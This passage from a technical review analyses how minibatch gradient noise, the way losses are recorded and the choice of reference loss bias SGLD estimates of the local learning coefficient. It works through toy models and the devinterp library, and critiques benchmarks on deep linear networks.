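For the loss w⁴/2 with n = 100,000, β = 1/log n, b = 512 and ε = 0.0001, nβ is about 8,686. Before noise is added, one step moves w to w(1 − εnβw²), which is further from zero only if |w| is above about 1.5. The typical |w| under the target is 0.07, and the target density is lower at 1.5 than at zero by a factor of about e^23,000. The injected noise moves the chain by only about 0.01 per step. An infinitely long chain would eventually escape, so it has no stationary distribution, but no feasible run would be long enough to show the escape.

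One can turn this into a local guarantee by changing the loss outside a large ball so that its gradient grows only linearly. A chain that never leaves the ball takes the same steps on both losses, and the consistency theorem can then apply to the altered loss. This argument still needs a proof that the chain stays in the ball for the whole run. Hitchcock and Hoogland leave this open and call the "effective support" of the chains a central issue in explaining why these samplers work. They point out that a theorem for compact parameter sets would not settle it, because nothing confines their chains to a compact set.

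A chain is harder to keep near its starting point when the minima form a valley. Let the model be f(x) = uvx, with inputs ±1 and a true output of zero, so that every point with v = 0 is a minimum. The curvature across the valley is u², and successive steps overshoot the valley floor by growing amounts when εnβu²/2 exceeds 2. With the settings above, this happens when |u| exceeds about 2.1. Hitchcock and Hoogland use a Gaussian factor with γ = 1, which alone lets u move by about 1 in either direction, so a chain that starts at u = 1 could reach the unstable region in an ordinary run. The growing oscillations in v may push u back down or cause numerical overflow, which Hitchcock and Hoogland saw in some of their runs.

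### Noise that vanishes at the singular point

Consider the regression f(x) = w²x, where the inputs are ±1 with equal probability and the labels y are pure noise with variance 1. The loss on one example is (y − w²x)²/2. Its expected value is w⁴/2 plus a constant, so the minimum at w = 0 has λ = 1/4. The gradient for one example is

2w³ − 2wxy.

The gradient has mean 2w³ and variance Σ(w) = 4w². At the singular point w = 0, the gradient noise is zero even though the labels are still noisy, because the label noise in the gradient is multiplied by the derivative of the output, 2wx, which is zero there.

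For every well-specified model, Σ equals the Hessian at the true parameters, so there is no minibatch noise in any direction where the Hessian is zero. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) gives the name "label noise condition" to the weaker assumption that Σ is proportional to the Hessian at every minimum. A misspecified model can violate this condition. If the loss on one example were w⁴/2 + zw, where z is a random number with mean zero and variance 1, the expected loss would again be w⁴/2, but Σ would be 1 everywhere.

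Noise that varies with position also changes the shape of the distribution. Write K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) for the loss gap, and D(w) = 1 + ε(nβ)²Σ(w)/(4b) for the total noise relative to the injected noise. In one dimension, and if a continuous diffusion can stand in for the discrete steps, the stationary density is proportional to

(1/D(w)) exp(−nβ ∫ K′(w)/D(w) dw).

The factor 1/D concentrates the chain where the noise is weak, because the chain leaves noisy places sooner. But the D inside the integral lets the chain climb higher where the noise is strong. In the quartic regression, with the settings above, these effects nearly cancel in the average of w², which rises by about 1%. The average of w⁴, and with it the average loss gap, rises by about 8%.

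### An identity for homogeneous losses

The average loss is quicker to derive if K is zero only at the origin and homogeneous of degree k, meaning that K(cw) = c^k K(w) for every c > 0. The set where K is below δ is then a scaled copy of the set where K is below 1. Its volume is proportional to δ^(d/k), so λ = d/k.

Leave out the Gaussian factor and follow ‖w‖² along the diffusion. Three things change it on average, per unit of simulated time:

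- the gradient lowers it by nβ w·∇K, which equals nβkK by Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions;
- the injected noise raises it by d;
- the minibatch noise raises it by ε(nβ)² tr Σ(w)/(4b).

In the stationary distribution the average change is zero, so

nβE[K] = d/k + ε(nβ)²E[tr Σ(w)]/(4kb).

The loss-average estimator measures the left side. The first term on the right is the learning coefficient, and the second is the excess due to minibatch noise. For the quartic regression, E[w²] is about 0.0052, and the identity gives 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.27.

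For comparison, change the model to f(x) = wx. The loss gap is now w²/2, with unit curvature, and Σ = 1 at every w. The identity gives 0.5 + 1.84 = 2.34 instead of the correct 0.5. This is still too low, because each step now removes 43% of the distance to the minimum and a continuous diffusion is a poor approximation. Repeating the calculation for discrete steps adds the squared length of the gradient:

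nβE[K] = d/k + (ε(nβ)²/(4k)) (E[tr Σ(w)]/b + E‖∇K‖²).

The regular direction then gives 3.0, six times the correct value, while the quartic one stays at 0.27.

| Loss gap and noise | λ | Diffusion identity, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Discrete steps, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Discrete steps, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w²/2, Σ = 1 | 0.50 | 2.34 | 2.99 | 0.70 |
| w⁴/2, Σ = 4w² | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| w⁴/2, Σ = 1 (misspecified) | 0.25 | 1.17 | 1.19 | 0.34 |

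The last row shows that a flat minimum alone does not protect the estimate. If the noise stays constant, the estimate in the quartic direction is 4.8 times the correct value at the larger step size and 37% too high at the smaller one. That is only slightly better than in the regular direction, where it is six times the correct value and 40% too high, respectively. In the well-specified model, the noise fades as the chain approaches the minimum, and this protects the estimate.

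The protection also grows with the dataset. With ε and b fixed, the excess is proportional to (nβ)² in the regular direction but only to (nβ)^(3/2) in the quartic regression, because there the chain stays closer to zero as nβ grows and the noise shrinks with w².

### Drift along a valley

In the valley model f(x) = uvx, with labels that are again pure noise of variance 1, the loss gap is u²v²/2. The minima fill both axes. Suppose the chain is on the axis v = 0, away from the origin. Across the valley, the curvature and the noise variance are both u², so v quickly settles into a distribution with variance

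[1 + ε(nβ)²u²/(4b)] / (nβu²).

Along the valley, u moves slowly. Its drift is −nβuv²/2, which depends on how far v strays from the valley floor. Averaging over v gives

−1/(2u) − ε(nβ)²u/(8b).

The first term is a pull that comes from the shape of the loss and would be there even with exact gradients. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, derives this pull heuristically for products of even powers of two parameters. For more general losses, he identifies a candidate limiting process that moves along the minima towards more singular points, but he does not prove that the Langevin diffusion converges to it. Since the pull is part of the correct dynamics, a sampler that drifts towards a singular point is not necessarily biased.

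The second term comes from minibatch noise. It is the drift that a Gaussian prior on u would cause if it were centred at u = 0 with precision ε(nβ)²/(4b). In this model, u = 0 is the more degenerate point. The learning coefficient is 1/2 everywhere on the valley, but the multiplicity rises from 1 to 2 at the origin, so low-loss volume shrinks more slowly there.

With the settings above, the precision is about 3.7. At u = 1, the shape of the loss contributes a drift of −0.5 and minibatch noise contributes −1.8. The minibatch pull is the stronger of these two inward pulls wherever |u| exceeds about 0.52. A Gaussian factor centred on u = 1 with γ = 1 pulls the chain back toward u = 1, but with a drift of only 0.5 even at u = 0.

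The comparison with a prior applies only to motion along the valley. A real Gaussian prior lowers the average loss, whereas minibatch noise also heats the direction across the valley and raises it. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, gives the effect of the Gaussian factor for the loss u²v² with exact gradients. When the factor is centred on the origin,

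nβE[K] = 1/2 − γE[u²]/2.

The correction shrinks only logarithmically as nβ grows. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1/4, the average is about 0.43 instead of 0.5. To halve that shortfall, nβ would have to be more than a million times as large.

Adding minibatch noise to the same calculation for f(x) = uvx, where tr Σ = u² + v², gives

nβE[K] = 1/2 + [ε(nβ)²/(4b) − γ] E[u² + v²]/4.

The two errors have opposite signs and can cancel. If the precision due to minibatch noise equals γ, the estimate is exactly 1/2 under the diffusion approximation, even though the chain is sampling the wrong distribution. An accurate estimate at one step size is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is accurate.

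### How label noise moves SGD along valleys

Researchers have studied the same drift in training without SGLD's injected noise. In this work, *label noise* usually means fresh random errors that the algorithm adds to the labels at every step. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes two phases for small learning rates. SGD first reduces the training loss to zero, then moves among the zero-loss parameters to reduce an implicit penalty. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) prove that SGD with label noise converges to a stationary point of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty depends on the step size, the label noise and the batch size.

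The valley model agrees with this. Its minibatch drift is the one that would result from adding

(ε(nβ)²/(8b)) × the trace of the Hessian

to U, since the trace on the valley floor is u². Damian and colleagues also find that large learning rates penalise large Hessian eigenvalues more than small ones. In the valley model, discrete steps increase the total inward drift at u = 1 from 2.3 to 3.0, and the increase is larger where the valley is steeper.

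A penalty on the trace differs from a penalty on the learning coefficient. Suppose the true function is x instead of zero, so the valley is the curve uv = 1. Every point on it has λ = 1/2 and multiplicity 1, but the trace u² + v² is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Minibatch noise pulls the chain towards these balanced points even though they are no more degenerate than the rest.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) proves a general version for losses that do not change when one group of weights is multiplied by a positive number and another is divided by it. With two single weights, gradient descent in continuous time keeps u² − v² constant, while SGD makes it decay exponentially, as weight decay would. In their simulation, gradient descent with injected Gaussian noise wandered off along the valley. SGLD has both minibatch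 noise and injected noise. The injected noise keeps spreading the chain out, so SGLD does not collapse onto the balanced points as SGD does. The minibatch pull has little effect when its precision is small compared with γ.

*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Lee and colleagues, 2020) finds a similar contrast in a model that squares each of its d weights, a many-dimensional relative of f(x) = w²x. It proves that SGD with label noise and a suitable learning-rate schedule recovers a sparse true solution even when the weights start large. Langevin dynamics fails when the true weights are zero and n is at most d/3, because with high probability its target density has an infinite integral. Multiplying the density by a Gaussian would make the integral finite. In an image classifier trained with large batches, adding label noise improved validation accuracy by around 15%, compared with about 2% for Gaussian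 noise.

Larsson's pull towards singular points is consistent with this failure. In the valley model, the pull from the shape of the loss weakens as 1/u with distance u from the singular point, while the pull from minibatch noise grows in proportion to u. Far out on a long valley, exact Langevin dynamics is therefore pulled back only very weakly.

All these effects depend on noise that persists at the minima. HaoChen and colleagues note that if a model fits every example exactly, minibatch SGD stays where it is, because both the gradient and its noise are zero. In the experiments of *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023), label noise reduced the trace of the Hessian, and minibatch SGD without label noise found solutions with a much larger test loss. Lau and colleagues used deep linear networks with noiseless labels, so their experiments would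 not show a drift caused by label noise. The 2019 paper on implicit regularisation raises the possibility that a sufficiently large and complex training set could produce a similar effect without added label noise.

The drift also takes time. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that label-noise SGD gets close to the flattest zero-loss solution in a number of steps proportional to 1/κ², up to logarithms, where κ is the learning rate. In the valley model, minibatch noise alone reduces u by a factor of e in 8b/(ε²(nβ)²) steps, which has the same dependence on the learning rate. This is about 5,400 steps at ε = 0.0001, well within an ordinary run, but it would be about two billion steps with unit label noise and the settings Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks. In 50,000 steps at their step size, the injected noise moves each parameter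 by only about 0.03, so the chain would explore little of a long valley in any case.

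## How does minibatch noise distort the loss average used to estimate a learning coefficient?

The loss-average estimator multiplies the difference between two losses by nβ, which is about 8,686 in the running example (n = 100,000 and β = 1/log n), so small errors in either loss matter. An estimate from SGLD equals the exact posterior value plus three errors, each multiplied by nβ:

- the path error: the average of L_n over the parameters that the chain visits, minus its average under the tempered local posterior;
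- the recording error: the average recorded loss, minus the average of L_n at the same parameters;
- the reference error: the true L_n(w*), minus the number that the program uses for it.

Only the path error comes from sampling the wrong distribution, so even a perfect sampler can give a useless estimate if the program measures the losses inaccurately.

### Gradient noise raises the estimate

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, remark that an SGLD-based estimate is probably biased even in the long run, by an amount that depends on the step size, and ask whether anyone can quantify this bias. Near a regular minimum, the quadratic model answers the question. Each direction contributes 1/2 to λ, and minibatch noise multiplies that contribution by 1 + r, where r is the ratio of minibatch-noise variance to injected-noise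 variance in that direction. Summing r/2 over all directions gives

path error ≈ ε(nβ)² tr Σ/(8b)

for small steps and fresh batches. In the running example, discretisation adds a much smaller term, about εnβ tr A/8, where A is the Hessian of the loss.

Simulations by Majka and colleagues support the dependence on ε/b. They ran SGLD 10,000 times at each of eight batch sizes from 2 to 256, with 16,384 data points and a fixed step size. The variance between runs fell as the batch size grew. In a separate test, the variance depended more visibly on the step size when the dataset was larger. Both results fit a variance with one term proportional to 1/n and another proportional to the step size divided by the batch size. The second term raises the average loss. *Stochastic Gradient Leimkuhler-Matthews Integrator with Second Order Discretization Error* (2026) includes a more general theorem on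 the bias of SGLD, but the error expansions in its proof apply to functions with a bounded slope, which excludes a loss that grows quadratically.

At ε = 10⁻⁶ and b = 512, each unit of tr Σ adds about 0.018 to the estimate. This amount rises steeply with the dataset size n. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) kept ε at 10⁻⁵ and b at 32 while they increased n from 100 to 100,000, which raises the amount added per unit of tr Σ from about 0.00002 to 2.9. Their labels contained no noise, so tr Σ was zero at w* and their experiment hardly tested this term.

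The trace sums the noise over every parameter, whereas λ can be far below d/2. In a model with a million parameters and a λ of 1,000, an average noise ratio of 0.002 would double the estimate. The trace is small in a well-specified model because the noise vanishes along flat directions at the minimum. A misspecified model with a noise ratio of 0.01 in every direction could pass Welling and Teh's test and still have a path error of 5,000.

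### Gradient noise can look like a change in λ

Once the path error exceeds λ, the estimate mainly measures gradient noise rather than degeneracy. The estimate can also change between training checkpoints when λ does not. For example, suppose λ is 50 at two checkpoints, and tr Σ falls from 2,000 to 500 between them. At ε = 10⁻⁶ and b = 512, the estimate falls from 87 to 59.

How much tr Σ changes depends on the network and the stage of training. In the small image classifiers that Chaudhari and Soatto measured, the eigenvalues of Σ hardly changed over the last four-fifths of training, so this confusion may be more likely early on. But when a classifier's training loss falls to zero, its single-example gradients generally vanish too, so tr Σ falls as well.

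The same problem affects comparisons between networks. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18 image classifiers and found lower estimates after training with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum. They interpret lower estimates as a sign of simpler networks. Using the same sampler settings for every network fixes the multiplier ε(nβ)²/(8b), but not tr Σ. Noisy training tends to favour minima with a small Hessian trace, which is close to tr Σ in a well-specified model. Part of the difference in estimates could therefore come from the bias.

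The size of that part can be estimated with a few extra gradients. If g₁ and g₂ are the mean loss gradients of two independent batches at the same w, the average of ‖g₁ − g₂‖² is 2 tr Σ/b. The path error near a regular minimum is therefore about ε(nβ)²/16 times this average. Anyone who plots learning coefficient estimates over training could plot this error estimate beside them.

The usual checks on the sampler do not detect the path error. Lau and colleagues recommend waiting until the loss trace is flat, but a biased chain's trace also flattens. They also recommend choosing a step size that gives an average Metropolis acceptance probability between 0.9 and 0.95, but acceptance mainly measures discretisation error. (Their advice to increase the step size when acceptance is too low and reduce it when acceptance is too high is backwards.) In a well-specified model with 1,000 directions of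 equal curvature and b = 512, acceptance calculated from exact losses and gradients averages 0.95 when each step removes about 3% of the distance to the minimum. At that step size, minibatch noise raises the estimate from 500 to about 620.

The path error arises because minibatch noise makes the steps longer on average. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) instead uses steps that move every parameter up or down by a fixed distance, √ε in the present convention. The gradient affects only the probability of each direction, so every step has the same length whatever the batch. If the probabilities give the correct average move, the mean loss in a quadratic model is exactly right, with no discretisation error. But the probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, which requires the noise ratio to stay well below 1.

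### Recording a loss before or after the update

A loss recorded on a fresh batch B before the update is noisy but unbiased, because B is independent of the current parameters w.

The sampler then uses the same batch to move to w′. If the program now evaluates L_B(w′), the recorded loss is too low, because the step was chosen to reduce the loss on that particular batch. The minibatch noise ξ contributes −(ε/2)nβξ to the step, and ξ is also the gradient of L_B − L_n. To leading order, L_B(w′) is therefore too low by (ε/2)nβ‖ξ‖² on average. Since ‖ξ‖² averages tr Σ/b, multiplying by nβ gives

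recording error ≈ −ε(nβ)² tr Σ/(2b).

The recording error is four times as large as the path error and has the opposite sign, so the two add up to −3ε(nβ)² tr Σ/(8b). With tr Σ = 1,000, ε = 10⁻⁶ and b = 512, the path error is 18 and the recording error is −74. If the true λ is 50, the estimate is then about −5.

Lau and colleagues say a negative estimate may mean that w* is not near a local minimum or that the chain has moved to a region of lower loss. They suggest a smaller step size as one remedy. A smaller step also reduces the same-batch error, so if the estimate becomes positive, that does not show which problem made it negative.

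The error arises only if the program evaluates the model again on the same batch after the step. The program can still save the loss after the step without this error, as long as it uses the value of L_B(w) it computed for the gradient.

### Reshuffled batches

Even a loss recorded before the update can be biased if the batches are not independent. Under random reshuffling, the noise cancels over an epoch, so steps that lower the loss on the used batches relative to the full dataset raise it on the remaining ones, including the current batch. The recorded loss is too high, and for a chain that moves slowly compared with an epoch,

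recording error ≈ +ε(nβ)² tr Σ/(4b).

The table combines this with the path error for a quadratic model with equal curvature in every direction, trained with 195 batches per epoch. Each entry is the total minibatch error as a multiple of ε(nβ)² tr Σ/b. The variable x is the fraction of the distance to the minimum that one gradient step removes.

| Gradient batches | Recorded loss | x = 0.001 | x = 0.01 |
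|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Same batch, before the update | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fresh | Same batch, after the update | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Reshuffled | Same batch, before the update | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reshuffled | Same batch, after the update | −0.26 | −0.30 |
| Reshuffled | Independent batch or all data | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Reshuffling makes the path more accurate, but reusing the gradient batch to record the loss adds more error than reshuffling removes. Computing the loss on an independent batch removes nearly all the minibatch bias at x = 0.001. The scheme of Lau and colleagues, which shuffles once and repeats the same order, gives 0.25 and 0.21 when the program records the loss before the update. These errors were probably small in their deep linear networks, where Σ is zero at w*.

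### The reference loss

An error in the reference loss shifts the estimate, and running the chain longer does not reduce the shift. Suppose single-example losses at w* have a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean over a batch of 512 then has a standard deviation of 0.022, which multiplying by nβ increases to about 190. If the program uses one batch for the reference, its estimate of λ is typically off by about 190.

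Each loss recorded along the chain is as noisy as the reference loss, but the program averages the recorded losses. With 1,000 independent batches, their contribution to the error falls to about 6. The reference loss enters only once, so extending the chain does not reduce its error. Chains that share a reference also share its error, so close agreement between them is not evidence that the reference is accurate.

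Computing L_n(w*) on the full dataset, as Lau and colleagues do, removes the reference error. In this example, that requires forward passes over 195 batches, while the chain requires forward and backward passes over 1,000 batches.

The same full pass can also reduce the noise in the recorded losses. The program stores the loss of each example at w*, which takes only n numbers. Whenever it records L_B(w), it subtracts the mean loss of the same examples at w*, so differences between easy and hard examples largely cancel. In a regular, well-specified model, the noise left in one paired difference, multiplied by nβ, has a standard deviation of √(nβd/b). With 100 parameters this is about 41 instead of 190, and averaging 1,000 differences leaves 1.3 instead of 6. The program must process each example the same way both times, so random data augmentation can undo the benefit. A callback that bfpill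 (2025) wrote for the devinterp library stores the initial loss of each input, which this pairing needs.

If the run consists of complete passes through the data, subtracting the full-data loss L_n(w*) gives the same answer as subtracting L_B(w*) batch by batch, because the mean of L_B(w*) over a complete pass is exactly L_n(w*). Discarding the first part of the run can break this equality unless the program discards whole passes.

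Replacing L_n(w*) with the lowest loss recorded along the chain is much worse, because noise makes some recorded losses too low and this method selects the lowest. Among 1,000 independent values with the noise above, the lowest is typically 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, which alone would add about 620 to the estimate. Cai includes this choice as a naive baseline in controlled experiments.

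Even an exact value of L_n(w*) is a poor reference if w* is not a minimum. For a loss with constant slope and no curvature, Cai derives an estimate that is, in the notation used here, −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, where g is the full-data gradient and γ the strength of the Gaussian factor. A slope of 0.001 gives −75 when γ = 1. In a direction with curvature 1, the same slope changes the estimate by only about −0.004, because curvature limits how far the chain can descend. A small slope is therefore a problem mainly along an almost flat direction, where training may not have finished.

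### What the devinterp library does

The research organisation Timaeus maintains devinterp, a Python library for estimating learning coefficients. According to the version 1 documentation, *devinterp.slt package*, the library by default averages the reference loss over as many batches as there are chains. With the default 10 chains, the reference error would be about 61 in the example above. With the default 100 draws per chain, the noise in 1,000 independent recorded losses would contribute only about 6. Users can avoid the larger error by computing the full-data loss themselves and passing it as `init_loss`.

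The library's default multiplier makes these numbers much smaller because, according to the same documentation, it calculates nβ from the batch size instead of the dataset size. For a batch of 512, nβ is 512/log 512, or about 82, instead of 8,686. The error from 10 reference batches then falls to about 0.6, and the path error at a given ε is about 11,000 times smaller. But the chain also samples a much wider distribution than the one in Watanabe's theorem, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean a better estimate of λ.

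The usage example in Timaeus' *devinterp.optim package* computes the loss and its gradient before taking the step, so a saved loss is the value from before the update. The documentation of the version 1 callbacks does not specify whether they run before or after the update. This makes no difference to a callback that reads the stored loss, but a callback that evaluates the model again should use a new batch.

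*A library for doing research on developmental interpretability* describes version 2 of DevInterp, which separates the data for sampling from the data for measuring losses. Users can specify several evaluation batches per draw and set nβ directly (the examples use nβ = 30). Separate evaluation batches remove the same-batch error if the program draws them independently of the gradient batches. Cai's algorithm does this explicitly, with separate random streams for the gradients, the recorded losses and the injected noise.

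### Choosing nβ, the step size and the batch size

Suppose a regular model has 100 parameters, so λ = 50, and its curvature and gradient variance are both 1 in every direction. The table shows the errors after 1,000 steps with fresh batches, at n = 100,000, β = 1/log n, b = 512 and ε = 10⁻⁶. The last three columns give the factor by which each error changes if the number of steps stays the same.

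| Source of error | Size in units of λ | Halve ε | Double b | Halve nβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minibatch noise in the path | +1.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Discretisation | +0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Finite run | ±3 | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Noise in recorded losses | ±6 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Reference from 10 batches | ±61 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

With these settings, it makes sense to improve the reference before reducing the step size, because a smaller step size would address a bias of 1.8 but leave a typical error of 61 unchanged.

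Doubling b has the same effect on the minibatch errors as halving ε and taking twice as many steps. Either change doubles the amount of data read, halves the path error and reduces the noise in the recorded losses by a factor of 1.4, while the simulated time stays the same. Smaller steps also reduce discretisation error, but larger batches may be faster because the hardware can process their examples in parallel.

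Lowering nβ reduces the path error most, but it also flattens the target density, so the chain's position stays correlated with its earlier positions for longer. The user can compensate by increasing ε by the same factor. The path error is then proportional to nβ/b, so halving nβ still halves it.

The cost of a small nβ is that the estimate may no longer measure the learning coefficient. In a quadratic direction with curvature a, the exact posterior contribution is

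½ · nβa/(nβa + γ),

because the Gaussian factor also confines the chain. With a = 0.01 and γ = 1, the contribution is 0.49 at nβ = 8,686, close to the correct 0.5. It falls to 0.23 at nβ = 82 and 0.12 at nβ = 30. A low multiplier therefore makes weakly curved directions look degenerate. It also lets the chain reach higher losses, where the shape of the loss may differ from its shape near the minimum. Using a smaller γ helps with the first problem, but gives the chain more freedom to leave the neighbourhood of w*.

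### Extrapolating from two batch sizes

The path error is proportional to 1/b, so two runs with different batch sizes can both detect it and remove it. The user runs the sampler with batches of b and 2b, keeping ε, nβ, γ and the number of steps the same. If λ̂(b) and λ̂(2b) are the two estimates, doubling the batch size halves the minibatch bias, and the combination

2λ̂(2b) − λ̂(b)

cancels it. The unknown tr Σ drops out, so the user does not have to measure it.

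In the model with 100 parameters, raising ε to 10⁻⁵ makes the bias easy to see. With fresh batches, the expected estimates are 69.9 at b = 512 and 60.5 at b = 1,024. Combining them gives 51.1. The remaining excess of 1.1 is discretisation error, which does not depend on the batch size but would shrink with a smaller step.

The extrapolated value is noisier than either estimate, as in the step-halving check described earlier. With 10,000 steps per run and an exact reference, the two estimates differ by about four standard errors, so the bias is detectable. The extrapolated value has a standard error of about 3.5, which paired losses reduce to about 1.2. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the expected difference would be only 0.9, which a run of this length would not detect reliably, so a small difference between two noisy estimates is weak evidence that the bias is small.

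The same-batch recording error is also proportional to 1/b, so the combination removes it too. The reference error does not change if both runs use the same reference, but it grows from 190 to about 330 if each run uses its own single batch, of 512 and 1,024 examples. The combination also does not correct for a chain that has not settled, or for the effect of the Gaussian factor.

The test fails if changing the batch size also changes another setting. Under the version 1 default in devinterp, increasing b from 512 to 1,024 raises nβ from 82 to 148. The two runs then sample different distributions, and the path error grows by a factor of about 1.6 instead of halving. Users of that version need to set nβ by hand so that both runs use the same value.

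Adaptive samplers cause a related problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend a version of SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients. When minibatch noise dominates those gradients, a larger batch size b makes them smaller, so the sampler takes longer steps. The path error then falls only as 1/√b, so the combination leaves about 40% of it.

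Reshuffling can cause an error in the other direction. If the program records losses on independent batches and the chain moves slowly compared with an epoch, the path error falls roughly as 1/b². Doubling the batch size then divides this error by four, so the combination subtracts too much and leaves an error half as large as the original, with the opposite sign.

The 1/b rule also breaks down when the noise is strong enough to change where the chain goes. In the valley model, a larger batch weakens the pull towards the flattest part of the valley, so the chain spends more time where tr Σ is large. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the path error by less than half. A third run with batches of 4b can detect such departures. If the rule holds, λ̂(b) − λ̂(2b) should be twice λ̂(2b) − λ̂(4b), within their standard errors. If it isn't, the remedy is to start again with a smaller step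 or larger batches.

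## What have tests of minibatch learning-coefficient estimates found?

Minibatch samplers with well-chosen step sizes have produced estimates close to the known learning coefficients of deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. These results support the method as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of minibatch noise, because the main tests either kept that noise weak or did not separate its effect from those of other settings.

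### Networks with a known answer

Deep linear networks have degenerate minima because many combinations of weight matrices have the same product. Aoyagi's 2024 formula gives the smallest λ among the optimal parameters. It depends only on the layer widths and the rank of the product matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the output. For example, a network with ten layers of width 1,000 has 10 million parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 5 million. If the product has rank 250, the formula gives a λ of about 373,000.

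Furman and Lau used this formula for the first large test of the SGLD estimator's accuracy. They say earlier checks had covered only two-dimensional toy models. For their test, they generated random networks, reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices, and started the sampler at the true parameters. The estimates followed the formula up to 100 million parameters, and were similarly accurate when the sampler started from parameters found by stochastic gradient descent. Lau and colleagues' original paper on the estimator, in the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2025, also reports results for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters.

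The formula is an imperfect benchmark for these runs because it gives the smallest coefficient of any optimal parameter, while the sampler estimates the coefficient at the w* where it starts. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but did not know that they were. Their main plot also has logarithmic axes, on which a 20% error is barely visible.

Furman and Lau call the step size the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain does not have time to spread out and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, the estimate is too high or the run ends in numerical overflow. Larger networks generally needed smaller steps and therefore longer runs. With the settings that Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, a regular direction with curvature 0.01 reaches only about half its eventual contribution to the estimate after 50,000 steps.

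Since the two errors have opposite signs, some step size in between will usually make the average error zero. Finding such a step size is therefore weak evidence that the sampler is accurate, especially if the tester chose it using the known answer.

### SGLD against full-gradient sampling

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, which uses full gradients and an accept-or-reject test. They used a network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. With the same step size, the two methods gave closely matching estimates at every dataset size, and SGLD was much faster on the larger datasets.

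The accept-or-reject test removes discretisation error as well as minibatch noise, so this comparison measures both errors together. Both errors raise the estimate in a quadratic model, so close agreement suggests that both were small. The agreement does not show that either estimate was right, since the true λ of this network is unknown. Two chains that start at w* and use the same step size would also share much of the error from stopping too early.

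The comparison's main weakness is that its labels had no noise. Linear regression with standard normal inputs shows how much this matters. With k inputs and exact labels, minibatch noise causes (k + 1)/b times as much bias as discretisation. Label noise of variance 1 adds a further nβ/b times the discretisation bias. With 20 inputs, batches of 32 and n = 100,000, these factors are 0.66 and about 270. A network is not a linear regression, but the comparison probably left out most of the minibatch noise that would occur with real data.

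Furman and Lau also multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a number and divided the next layer by it, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as this number varied over eight orders of magnitude. But they set the step sizes of the rescaled layers by hand to match the rescaling. With correctly matched steps, the new chain retraces the old one except for the effect of the Gaussian factor, so this test reveals little about sampling error.

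### Five samplers on the same problems

Hitchcock and Hoogland built a better benchmark by generating parameter settings whose exact local learning coefficient they could calculate. Their "special" settings are the most degenerate optimal ones, and they could generate these in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The "generic" settings are less degenerate on average, but calculating their coefficients is so slow that Hitchcock and Hoogland used networks with at most about 10,000 parameters.

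They compared five samplers: SGLD, its RMSProp version, an Adam version that also averages recent gradients, stochastic-gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the thermostat of Ding and colleagues. Every run used a million data points, batches of 500, γ = 1 and β = 1/log n. A single chain took 50,000 steps, and they discarded the first 90%. They repeated this on 100 problems for each setting and varied the step size.

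Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant fraction of the SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. The RMSProp and Adam versions were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less between problems. Their advantage was clear at 1 million and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less clear at 100,000.

Hitchcock and Hoogland favour RMSProp partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, the estimates can be orders of magnitude above d/2, the largest value the learning coefficient can take, and the recorded losses show large spikes. The Adam version gets worse gradually, so a user who doesn't know the true value could miss the problem.

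The ranking was different in the small networks that allowed both generic and special parameters. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the thermostat did best overall there, although Hitchcock and Hoogland had tuned every sampler's step size for accuracy. SGLD's estimates were accurate at generic parameters but too low at special ones. Larger steps did not help much and caused more runs to fail. Estimates from the RMSProp and Adam versions were systematically too high at generic parameters, and Hitchcock and Hoogland do not explain why.

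One possible cause is that the published pseudocode omits a drift term. A sampler needs this term when its step size varies with w, as in Fisher scoring. In one dimension, omitting it makes the density too high wherever the steps are small. RMSProp takes small steps where gradients are large, which is usually at higher losses, so the omission would raise the estimate. This would explain the direction of the error, but not why the error was clearer at generic parameters.

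### How much minibatch noise did the benchmark contain?

Unlike the ReLU comparison, the benchmark of Hitchcock and Hoogland includes label noise, with variance σ² in each output. Their listed settings do not give σ², but the results suggest that it was small. According to their formula, the reference loss comes from the first batch alone. At width 25, the typical error from this reference is

nβσ²√(2 × 25/500), or about 23,000σ².

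If σ² = 1/2, their loss equals the negative log-likelihood up to a constant, and the reference error would be about 11,000. The five-layer network has 3,125 parameters, so its learning coefficient cannot exceed about 1,560. Accurate estimates at this size would therefore be impossible unless the noise was much weaker or the code used a better reference loss than the one in the formula.

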